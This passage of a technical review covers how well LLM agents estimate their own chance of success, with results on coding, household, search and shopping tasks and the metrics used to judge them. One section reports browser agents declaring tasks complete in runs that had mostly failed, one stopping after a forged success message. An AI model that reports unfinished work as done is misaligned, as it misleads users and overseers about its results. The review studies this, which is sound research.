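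In the Tiger problem, the agents without the engine always opened a door immediately and avoided the tiger in 32 of 40 runs. The agent with the engine listened 1.45 times on average and avoided it in 38. At a belief of 0.85, opening a door has an expected value of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$ points, so even a calibrated belief can be too weak to justify opening a door. A repeat with the same engine set-up succeeded in only 21 of 25 runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

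The Tiger runs contained no pairs of different histories with the same belief, so Chattopadhayay and Halder could not calculate JSD for that task. They found 24 such pairs in a second task, in which the agent scanned and attacked six simulated machines. They sampled each agent's choice five times after each history. The table gives their results in bits.

| Agent | Median JSD | Middle half of JSD values | Machines compromised |
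|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 0 | 0–0 | 32.5% |
| Own notes | 0.06 | 0–1 | 40.8% |
| Belief-State Engine | 0 | 0–0.33 | 42.1% |

The most consistent agent saw only the latest scan result and compromised the fewest machines. It could react the same way to the same observation even if it had little information about the hidden state. Low JSD on this test, like low entropy, is therefore not a sign of competence.

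A consistent agent can also have a JSD above zero. With five samples per history, an agent that always chose between two actions with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would have an average JSD of 0.09 bits, more than the median for the agent with notes. The prompts also listed the steps remaining and the machines already compromised, which the calculated belief did not cover. A second attack on the same machine earned nothing, so the right action could differ between two histories with the same belief.

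## Confidence of coding agents and other long-running agents

A coding agent may run dozens of commands to fix one bug. Evaluators cannot compute the best command at each step, so they cannot calculate regret or JSD from an optimal policy, as they can in a maze. But they can test the finished code and compare the result with the agent's estimate of its chance of success.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

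In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues did this for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems from real software projects. On average, the tasks require changes to 107 lines in four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of them, Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%.

For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. It had read-only access throughout, so it could not change the code or run the tests. Before the work, it could read the task and the code. During the work, it saw the run so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. After the work, it reviewed the finished patch, either with a neutral prompt or with one that told it to look for bugs first.

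| Model (success rate) | Estimate | Mean estimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | After, bugs first | 61% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After, bugs first | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
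| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | After, bugs first | 47% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

All the estimates were far too high. Always stating the model's true success rate would have given a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, better than any score in the table. Across all models and methods, the estimate was at least 70% for 62% of the failed attempts, but below 30% for only 11% of the successful ones.

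For all three models, the agent's estimate before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than the neutral reviewer's estimate afterwards, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because it did not know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer estimated 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

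The evidence for a general pattern is weak, though. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the 95% intervals for AUROC are wide. For GPT, the interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, it is 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after.

Asking for bugs first lowered the mean estimates by 12 to 15 points. Any such drop improves calibration when estimates are too high, so the researchers checked whether estimates fell more for failed patches than for successful ones. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points for failed patches and 11 for successful ones. Gemini's fell by 18 and 5 points, and Claude's by 16 and 8. These larger gaps suggest that the search for bugs provided some new information, but neither was significant. The search more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

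Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure (with 50% as the cut-off) in 87% of cases, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. When the models looked for bugs before predicting, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

### Lower ECE without better ranking

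Claude became much less confident as its runs went on.

| Share of steps completed | Mean estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| 75% | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

The true success rate was 0.27, so the mean estimate started 31 points too high and ended 10 points too low. ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.21 because the final error was smaller. AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. With 27 successes, that fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign that Claude was learning which runs would fail. Its estimates dropped more in successful runs (by 0.46) than in failed ones (by 0.38). An evaluator who saw only the ECE would have concluded that Claude's judgement improved with experience of the task.

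ECE and AUROC can also rank methods in opposite orders. Kaddour and colleagues combined the estimates from before and after the work. For GPT, taking the higher of the two gave a better AUROC than taking the lower (0.68 versus 0.57) but a worse ECE (0.44 versus 0.32).

The clearest example is Platt scaling, which adjusts estimates to match observed outcomes. It replaces each estimate $q$ with

$$\tilde q = \sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(q) + b\bigr),$$

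where $\mathrm{logit}(q) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, $\sigma$ is the inverse of that function, and $a$ and $b$ are two fitted numbers. Applied to GPT's neutral reviews, it reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 from looking for bugs. With a positive $a$, this keeps the order of the estimates, so the AUROC was still 0.58.

Kaddour and colleagues do not say whether they fitted the two numbers on held-out tasks. The ECE of 0.01 suggests that they did not use a separate test set. On 100 new tasks, even a forecaster that always stated the true success rate of 35% would have an average ECE of about 0.04, because the number of successes varies by chance. Fitting and testing on the same 100 tasks, directly or through cross-validation, removes most of that error.

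*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a November study of eight models that judge their own progress in physical tasks, describes a stricter procedure. It divides the tasks into five groups, fits the rescaling on four and tests it on the fifth, so runs of the same task never appear in both the fitting and test data. Before rescaling, the models were generally overconfident, but the AUROC of their confidence ranged from 0.53 to 0.93 depending on the model and the kind of judgement. Every model ranked its judgements about what a single step had changed less well than its judgements about overall progress.

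### Why step confidences cannot be multiplied

Some agents report a confidence for each step. Lin and colleagues use a coin to show why multiplying these step confidences doesn't give a correct confidence for the whole run, even when each one is calibrated.

Suppose a run succeeds only if both of its two steps do, and both steps succeed when a fair coin lands heads and fail when it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is calibrated for each. The product of the two confidences is 1/4, but the run succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the run never succeeds.

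For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, the probability that both succeed is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With both rates at 1/2, this is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac{\rho}{4}$, which gives 1/2 when $\rho = 1$ and 0 when $\rho = -1$.

In a coding run, the success of every step may depend on whether the agent understood the bug report. Suppose each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time. The whole run succeeds 36% of the time if the steps fail independently, but 95% of the time if they all fail exactly when the agent has misunderstood the report.

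Multiplying the steps' probabilities of success gives the probability that they all succeed, provided each is conditional on every earlier step having succeeded. These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate for late steps because few runs get that far without an error. The product equals the run's probability of success only if any failed step ruins the run, but an agent that can read an error message and try again may recover.

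Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a limit of 50 steps. They counted a step as right if it did not lengthen the remaining plan of an expert program. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 0.49, but the measured probability of completing those steps without a wrong one was 0.62. For all 50 steps, the two values were 0.14 and 0.27. Multiplication underestimated the probability of an error-free run because wrong steps were concentrated in some of the runs.

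When an agent states its confidence at each step, overconfidence can cause a much larger error in the opposite direction. If an agent states 0.9 at each of four independent steps but has only a 70% chance of succeeding at each, the product of its stated confidences is 0.66, while its true chance of completing all four is 0.24. When Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, answered chains of four unrelated questions, ECE rose from 0.16 to 0.20 for single questions to 0.36 to 0.53 for the chains. In the one condition where errors were correlated, compounded overconfidence contributed 0.468 to the error and the correlation only 0.048.

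### Calibration at checkpoints

An evaluator can avoid multiplication by asking the agent at several points how likely the whole run is to succeed. Lin and colleagues call such estimates calibrated if, for every step number $t$ separately,

$$\Pr\bigl(Y = 1 \mid \hat R(h_t) = r\bigr) = r.$$

$h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $\hat R(h_t)$ is the agent's estimate at that point, and $Y = 1$ means the run eventually succeeds. The probability covers only runs that reach step $t$.

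That restriction matters because it excludes runs that have already ended. For example, an agent might do 100 runs, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones. All the easy runs succeed within ten steps. The hard ones all last beyond step 40, and 20% of them succeed. The agent states a confidence of 0.4 whenever asked.

| Checkpoint | Runs still going | Eventually successful | Stated confidence | Confidence minus success |
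|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 100 | 60% | 0.4 | −0.20 |
| Step 40 | 50 | 20% | 0.4 | +0.20 |
| Both pooled | | 47% | 0.4 | −0.07 |

The agent goes from underconfident to overconfident without changing its estimate, because only the hard runs are still going at step 40. Pooling the two checkpoints makes the agent look almost calibrated.

Lin and colleagues define a trajectory-checkpoint ECE (TC-ECE), which puts the estimates from all checkpoints into the same bins and compares them with the final outcomes. This pooling can hide errors in this way, so they also recommend reporting the signed gap (confidence minus success) at different stages of the run. In 2026 they tested four models, two on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article, and two on household tasks in ALFWorld. The early and late gaps in the table average over several step numbers for HotpotQA and cover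 the first ten and last ten of the 50 steps for ALFWorld.

| Model | Task | Step limit | Runs | Success | Early gap | Late gap | TC-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 6 | 300 | 66% | −0.096 | +0.286 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 6 | 300 | 72% | +0.245 | +0.608 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 50 | 512 | 51% | −0.117 | +0.420 | 0.209 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ALFWorld | 50 | 416 | 32% | +0.301 | +0.832 | 0.650 |

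All four models were more overconfident late in the run than early, though Gemini's late gap comes from only 13 checkpoints. The two Qwen models began underconfident, so their pooled error is much smaller than their late error. Rescaling Qwen2.5-32B's estimates with a single curve for all steps reduced its TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged.

The disappearance of successful runs explains part of this pattern, but it cannot fully explain Llama's results. Llama's late gap of 0.83 means its stated confidence was at least 0.83 near the end, while its early gap and success rate imply a confidence of only about 0.6. Its stated confidence therefore rose as the remaining runs became less likely to succeed.

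The experiments also included a forecast based only on the number of steps taken so far. In ALFWorld, this baseline was better than stated confidence on every measure. On Qwen3.5-9B's runs, its AUROC was 0.755, compared with 0.533 for stated confidence. On Llama's runs, the figures were 0.768 and 0.293. Llama's stated confidence was worse than guessing because it tended to be higher at checkpoints in runs that failed. The step number works well in ALFWorld because success ends a run early. Runs of the easiest task type took 16 steps on average and 97% succeeded, while runs of the hardest took 46 steps and 13.5% succeeded.

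On HotpotQA, where two thirds of Qwen's runs took exactly three steps, the step number had an AUROC of 0.562, compared with 0.591 for stated confidence. With Gemini, the step number was no better than guessing (0.495), and stated confidence ranked the runs significantly better.

Such a baseline must not use the total length of the run, which is unknown while the agent is still working. Of Qwen's HotpotQA runs that finished in three steps, 77% succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. Adding the total length inflated the baseline's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645.

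Rescaling Llama's estimates produced an extreme case of good calibration without discrimination. TC-ECE fell from 0.650 to below 0.001, but AUROC was 0.498, which is about chance level. The rescaling had turned nearly every estimate into the same number, and the Brier score of 0.098 was exactly that of a constant forecast.

In ALFWorld, both models were underconfident about single steps on average, even late in the run when they were overconfident about the outcome. But at the first wrong step of a run, their stated confidence still averaged about 0.85. That step came 35% of the way through the run for Qwen and 20% for Llama. In about six out of ten runs with an error, the agent later got back to where it had been, measured by the expert program's remaining plan, yet no more than one in ten succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agent used to undo the error.

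### Confidence at the end of a search

Confidence can be far more useful at the end of a run than in the middle. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models in August 2026, ranging from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6, on research tasks that involve searching the web for an answer. They asked each model to state its confidence at every step. At the last step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of the token-based measures exceeded 0.60, and even at 90% of the run none reached 0.70.

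Li and colleagues explain this by agents' changes of direction. An agent's confidence in a line of search that it later abandons does little to predict whether the next one will work. In 87% of runs on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, the agent gave up a line of search at least once, and the average was 8.5 times per run. The correlation between confidence and the final result was below 0.15 in the five steps before the last such change, and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

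Final confidence worked much better here than in the SWE-bench Pro experiment. The tasks differ in what the agent can observe. A research agent may find a page that matches every detail of the question, which is good evidence that its answer is right, or it may find nothing, which is a sign that its answer is a guess. A coding agent always ends with a patch, and the reviewers in the SWE-bench Pro experiment could not run it. The research result also combines eight attempts at each question, so part of the AUROC may reflect the difference between easy and hard questions.

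For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. In their experiments, this worked better than intervening during the run.

### Predicting success from the whole run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, did not rely on a single estimate. In January 2026, they recorded the probability of every token that an agent generated and summarised each run with 48 features. These describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, its values at the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A logistic regression then turns the features $\mathbf{x}$ into a probability of success:

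$$C = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x} + b).$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ are fitted to runs with known outcomes. One version sets most weights to zero, which reduces the risk of overfitting with only a few hundred runs. The study covered six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The table compares the sparse version with stated confidence on three question sets: SimpleQA (facts), GPQA (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge).

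| Questions | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Stated | 0.121 | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| | Whole run | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | Stated | 0.454 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| | Whole run | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Stated | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| | Whole run | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

On GPQA, the features clearly added information. Rescaling the token probabilities of the last step lowered their ECE from 0.424 to 0.139 but left the AUROC at 0.61, whereas the whole-run model reached an AUROC of 0.71. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE fell by 95% but the AUROC rose by only 0.03. Most of the drop in ECE came from lowering estimates that were far too high. If an agent answered 10% of the questions correctly, a constant forecast of 10% would also have a Brier score of 0.09.

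The difference between level and ranking also appeared when Zhang and colleagues trained the regression on one set of questions and applied it to another. A version trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, ranked answers to Humanity's Last Exam as well as one trained on that exam (an AUROC of 0.645 against 0.644), but its probabilities were much less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.504 against 0.031). In other cases both measures were worse. A version trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.304 and an AUROC of 0.629 on GPQA, compared with 0.102 and 0.706 for a version trained on GPQA itself.

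They then trained a general version on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools. The general version had the best ECE, 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a version trained on GAIA itself. The GAIA-trained version had the better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245) and the better AUROC (0.686 against 0.647), so it would be better for deciding which runs to check.

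The method needs token probabilities, which many vendors hide, and the version tested here works only after a run has ended. Its features include the number of steps, so it can also benefit from the link between a run's total length and failure, which made the hindsight baseline of Lin and colleagues look strong.

### Harder tasks and newer models

Agents lower their estimates when tasks get harder. In October 2026, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026, *Blind Spots*) asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting them. The tasks came from two sets, TBLite and Terminal-Bench 2.1, and TBLite was easier for all three models. Each approximate prediction below is the model's success rate plus its reported overconfidence.

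| Model | TBLite: predicted | TBLite: actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1: predicted | Terminal-Bench 2.1: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

The predictions fell by almost as much as the success rates, so overconfidence grew by only two or three points. All three models' predictions therefore tracked the increase in difficulty, but they were much too high on both sets. An average over a set can hide large errors on single tasks. For one task that involved a web connection with login tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

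A task's description and code help predict its difficulty. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) models an agent's probability of success on a task as $\sigma(\theta-\beta)$, where $\theta$ is the agent's ability and $\beta$ is the task's difficulty. It estimates the difficulty of new tasks from the problem statement, the code, the tests and the reference solution. On SWE-bench Pro, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.656 for predictions based only on each agent's average success rate.

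These values are not directly comparable with the 0.51 to 0.64 from Kaddour and colleagues, because these pool many agents and partly reflect differences in ability between them. The predictor was also given the reference solution, which a working agent never has. But even when the problem statement was the only information about the task, the AUROC was about 0.72, so an agent could probably predict its failures better than the models Kaddour and colleagues tested.

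Newer models also misjudge how long their own work will take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on tasks that included coding, computer use and automated research. The agents' forecasts of their running time were mostly too high. When they estimated the time after a run without time information, the typical error grew fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable. These errors are about time, so they do not measure how well the agents can predict success.

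Some agents express confidence by declaring a task finished. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports on agents that used websites altered to cause problems. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared completion in at least 99% of runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those runs had also failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message, and stopped without checking the order.

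### Asking for help

Data from deployed agents suggest that they ask for help more often when a task is harder. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification about twice as often on the most complex tasks as on simple ones, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The sample was 500,000 interactive sessions, according to Anthropic's figure captions, reprinted by MarketNews.

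Claude Code may ask more questions on complex tasks because it recognises that they are difficult, but there are other explanations. Complex tasks take more steps, which gives it more occasions to ask, and their instructions may leave more undecided. The published figures do not link the questions to outcomes, so an evaluator cannot tell whether Claude Code asked in the runs that would otherwise have failed. This matters most where people pay less attention. Among requests sent through Anthropic's API, 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex ones.

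Even a perfectly calibrated estimate would not settle when an agent should ask. Lin and colleagues recommend estimating how much an intervention would improve the result:

$$A_i(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{do}(i), h_t] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h_t].$$

Here $U$ is the value of the outcome and $i$ is the intervention, such as asking the user a question. Suppose two coding runs each have a 40% chance of failing. In the first, the agent is unsure which of two file formats the user wants, and asking would cut the risk to 10%. In the second, the agent has already deleted the only copy of data it may need, and asking cannot recover it. Asking therefore raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points in the first run and does not change it in the second.

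## Difficulty, progress and foresight in household, text-game and shopping tasks

When Lin and colleagues tested agents on ALFWorld's household tasks, the number of steps taken so far predicted success better than the agents' stated confidence. An agent whose confidence merely falls as a run gets longer can therefore appear to be judging its own work. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), Hathidara separated the reasons confidence can predict success and tested which of them improve with training.

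### The tasks and the agent

ALFWorld describes rooms in text and gives the agent a chore, such as cleaning a spatula and putting it on the dining table. The agent replies with commands to move around, open things and handle objects. According to *Multi²* (2026), there are six types of chore, and the agent gets feedback on success only when it completes the whole instruction.

*TextWorld* (2018) describes a program that generates text adventure games. The games' descriptions reveal only part of the game's state, and researchers can control how the program builds each game. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. The agent gets one of 12,087 shopping instructions, searches, clicks through products and options, and buys a product. The run succeeds only if the purchase meets every requirement.

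Difficulty in these tasks depends on the agent. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a script that searches the furniture in a fixed order and checks at each stop only whether the object is there. It solved all 134 games in ALFWorld's standard set of unseen games. Trained agents with 7 billion parameters solve about 90%, but the 2024 model Qwen2.5-7B solved 18.7% without such training.

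Hathidara used the same Qwen model. At each step, the model chose an action from a list and then wrote a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the run would eventually succeed. Hathidara scored missing or unreadable numbers as 50%. Hathidara used eventual success as the target because several actions can be reasonable at the same step.

### Three reasons for a correct ranking

Every step gets the label of its run, so AUROC here compares steps from successful runs with steps from failed ones. Confidence can rank them correctly for three reasons:

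- The agent recognises that the task is easy.
- Its confidence falls as the run goes on, and late steps come mostly from failed runs.
- It recognises that this attempt is going better than other attempts at the same task. Hathidara calls this attempt-level foresight.

In the invented example below, three imaginary agents state their confidence during the same four runs. Each cell lists their confidence at successive steps.

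| Task | Attempt | Outcome | Judges only the task | Counts only steps | Judges only the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug (easy) | 1 | Success | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Mug (easy) | 2 | Success | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Egg (hard) | 1 | Success | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Egg (hard) | 2 | Failure | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |

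Hathidara calculates AUROC in four ways. Pooled AUROC compares steps from all runs. Between-task AUROC first replaces each confidence with the average for its task, which removes any difference in confidence between attempts at the same task. Within-task AUROC compares only steps from successful and failed attempts at the same task. Depth-matched within-task AUROC also requires the two steps to have the same step number.

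| AUROC | Judges only the task | Counts only steps | Judges only the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Between-task | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Within-task | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Depth-matched within-task | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The agent that only counts steps does well on three of the four measures. Its between-task score is high because the long failed run lowers the average confidence for the egg task. Depth matching removes this advantage, and so does looking only at the first two steps, where this agent scores 0.5 on every measure and the other two agents keep their scores. Hathidara therefore also reports results for the first three steps and for the first step alone.

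With many tasks, pooled AUROC contains almost no information about foresight. If $w$ is the share of success-failure pairs that come from the same task, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{same task}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{different tasks}}.$$

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent solved one coding task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these rates has a pooled AUROC of 0.90 but a within-task AUROC of 0.50. AUROC compares pairs of one successful and one failed attempt. In this example, 18% of those pairs come from the same task, but in the study's main datasets at most 0.07% do.

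One of those datasets contains 80,036 coding runs by Llama 3 models. A predictor that used only how often a model failed each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. A predictor that used the first five turns of each run had an AUROC of 0.686 when pooled and 0.543 within tasks.

The same issue affects tests on single questions. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, reconstructed a probe that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer will be right. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.849 when all attempts were pooled, but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) had already proposed a measure of confidence within each question, because choosing among several answers to one question requires it.

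### Training confidence on the outcome

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) used the Brier score to reward calibrated confidence in single answers. Hathidara applied the same idea to every step of a run. In live training, the agent makes six attempts at each of four tasks and then updates its policy, and it repeats this 120 times. Each attempt ends in success ($Y=1$) or failure ($Y=0$), and a step with stated confidence $c$ earns

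$$1-(c-Y)^2.$$

Suppose two of the six attempts succeed and the agent cannot yet tell which. A confidence of 1/3 earns 0.78 on average, and a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.46. In general, if the chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is

$$1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $c=p$.

The training algorithm is GRPO, which Yaldiz and colleagues also used. With $\bar Y$ as the success rate in the group of six attempts, $r$ as the step's reward and $\bar r$ as the average reward in the group, the step's advantage is

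$$A=(Y-\bar Y)+(r-\bar r).$$

Training reinforces outputs with a positive advantage. If all six attempts fail, the first term is zero everywhere, but the second term still favours low confidence at every step. The agent can therefore learn from the first step that this task is hard for it. It cannot learn to distinguish good attempts from bad ones, because the group contains no successful attempt.

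The reward also includes a small bonus for writing the confidence in the required format. Two of the four versions add $0.4c(1-c)$, which favours confidence near 0.5 and discourages the agent from always stating 0 or 1. In the simpler of these two versions, this moves the best answer from $c=p$ to

$$c=\frac{p+0.2}{1.4}.$$

An agent that maximised this reward would state 14% even when success was impossible. The other two versions instead reward confidence that differs from the group's average.

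### Results on recorded runs

Hathidara first trained the model on recorded runs, without letting it act. The model read the start of a run and wrote an action and a confidence. It earned rewards for matching the recorded action, for the format and for calibration. Each task had only one recorded run, so only pooled AUROC could be computed.

| Pooled AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
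| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Stated confidence before training, both factors removed | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.509 |
| Stated confidence after training, both factors removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

Despite the seemingly large gains, a predictor that used only the step number and output length did better than the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld. Hathidara then used regression to remove the part of the confidence explained by these two factors. The remainder still predicted success after training, whereas before training it had been close to chance, so the model had learned more than to lower its confidence as a run went on. It may have learned which tasks are hard, and this test cannot distinguish that from foresight.

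The ALFWorld result was unstable. With both factors removed, AUROC was 0.626 after 150 training steps, fell back to its untrained value of 0.534 after 200, and rose to 0.633 after 300.

Part of the gain came from learning the reply format. The untrained model often left out its confidence, and those steps counted as 50%. When it did state one, its AUROC was already 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld. The WebShop test data contained only about 20 steps from successful runs, which weakens that result. The 95% interval for the trained confidence is 0.773 to 0.910, which is probably too narrow because it treats steps from the same run as independent.

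The exact form of the calibration reward made little difference. Six forms, including one that used only the order of the confidences, gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882 on WebShop, compared with 0.559 for training without a calibration reward.

### Token entropy before and after training

Hathidara also tested token entropy (not policy entropy), averaged over the text the model wrote at each step. In the next table, lower entropy counts as higher confidence.

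| Pooled AUROC of token entropy | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| After training | 0.660 | 0.399 | 0.430 |

Before training, token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three environments. In ALFWorld, the 10% of steps with the lowest entropy came from successful runs 4.2 times as often as the average step. Stated confidence reached a similar figure, 4.3, only after training.

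In TextWorld and WebShop, steps from failed runs tended to have lower entropy after training than steps from successful ones, though the WebShop result could be chance because there were so few successes. An evaluator who still treated low entropy as a sign of success would have tended to pick steps from failed runs. Reversing the rule would give an AUROC of 0.60 in TextWorld, but the evaluator would need to know some outcomes to discover that the relationship had reversed.

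Overall entropy also fell, from 0.145 to 0.025 in ALFWorld. The training may have contributed to the reversal by rewarding the model for copying recorded actions whether or not the run had succeeded. The model could then become as sure of actions that made no progress as of those that did.

Training on correct answers can have a similar effect. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO and found that as accuracy rose, token probabilities became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones to the same question. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a milder change in Llama 3.1 8B, which still gave correct responses higher probabilities than incorrect ones after GRPO, but by a smaller margin.

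### Calibration of the live agent

In the live experiments, Hathidara trained the agent on 45 ALFWorld tasks and tested it on 128 others. A control version received a reward for format but none for calibration. The last column gives the range across the four calibration rewards.

| Measure | Untrained | Format reward only | Calibration rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053–0.115 |
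| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044–0.054 |
| Pooled AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Pooled AUROC, first step | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642–0.700 |
| Between-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Depth-matched within-task AUROC, all steps | 0.633 | 0.646 | 0.607–0.685 |

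The drop in ECE is the most striking result but one of the least informative. Hathidara acknowledges that much of it came from the agent learning how few steps belong to successful runs. The untrained agent succeeded in 20.1% of its runs, but those runs contained only 5.7% of its steps because failed runs last longer. If every failed run lasted the full 30 steps, successful runs averaged about seven. The agent's mean confidence was 47.5% before training and between 8% and 16% afterward.

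A forecaster that always predicted 5.7% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054, about as good as the trained agents'. The bonus for confidence near 0.5 also explains why ECE differed between versions. The two versions with the bonus stated 16% on average and had an ECE of about 0.115, while the two without it stated about 8% and had an ECE of about 0.054.

AUROC is better evidence that the agent learned to tell steps apart. In the first three steps, pooled AUROC rose by between 0.048 and 0.101 under the four calibration rewards, all significant gains. The control's gain of 0.019 could be due to chance. Success rates stayed at about 20%, so the agent's confidence estimates improved without hurting its performance.

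Over the trained agents' whole runs, the step number still predicted success better than their stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.827 to 0.845 compared with 0.742 to 0.799. In the first three steps, the step number was no better than guessing.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

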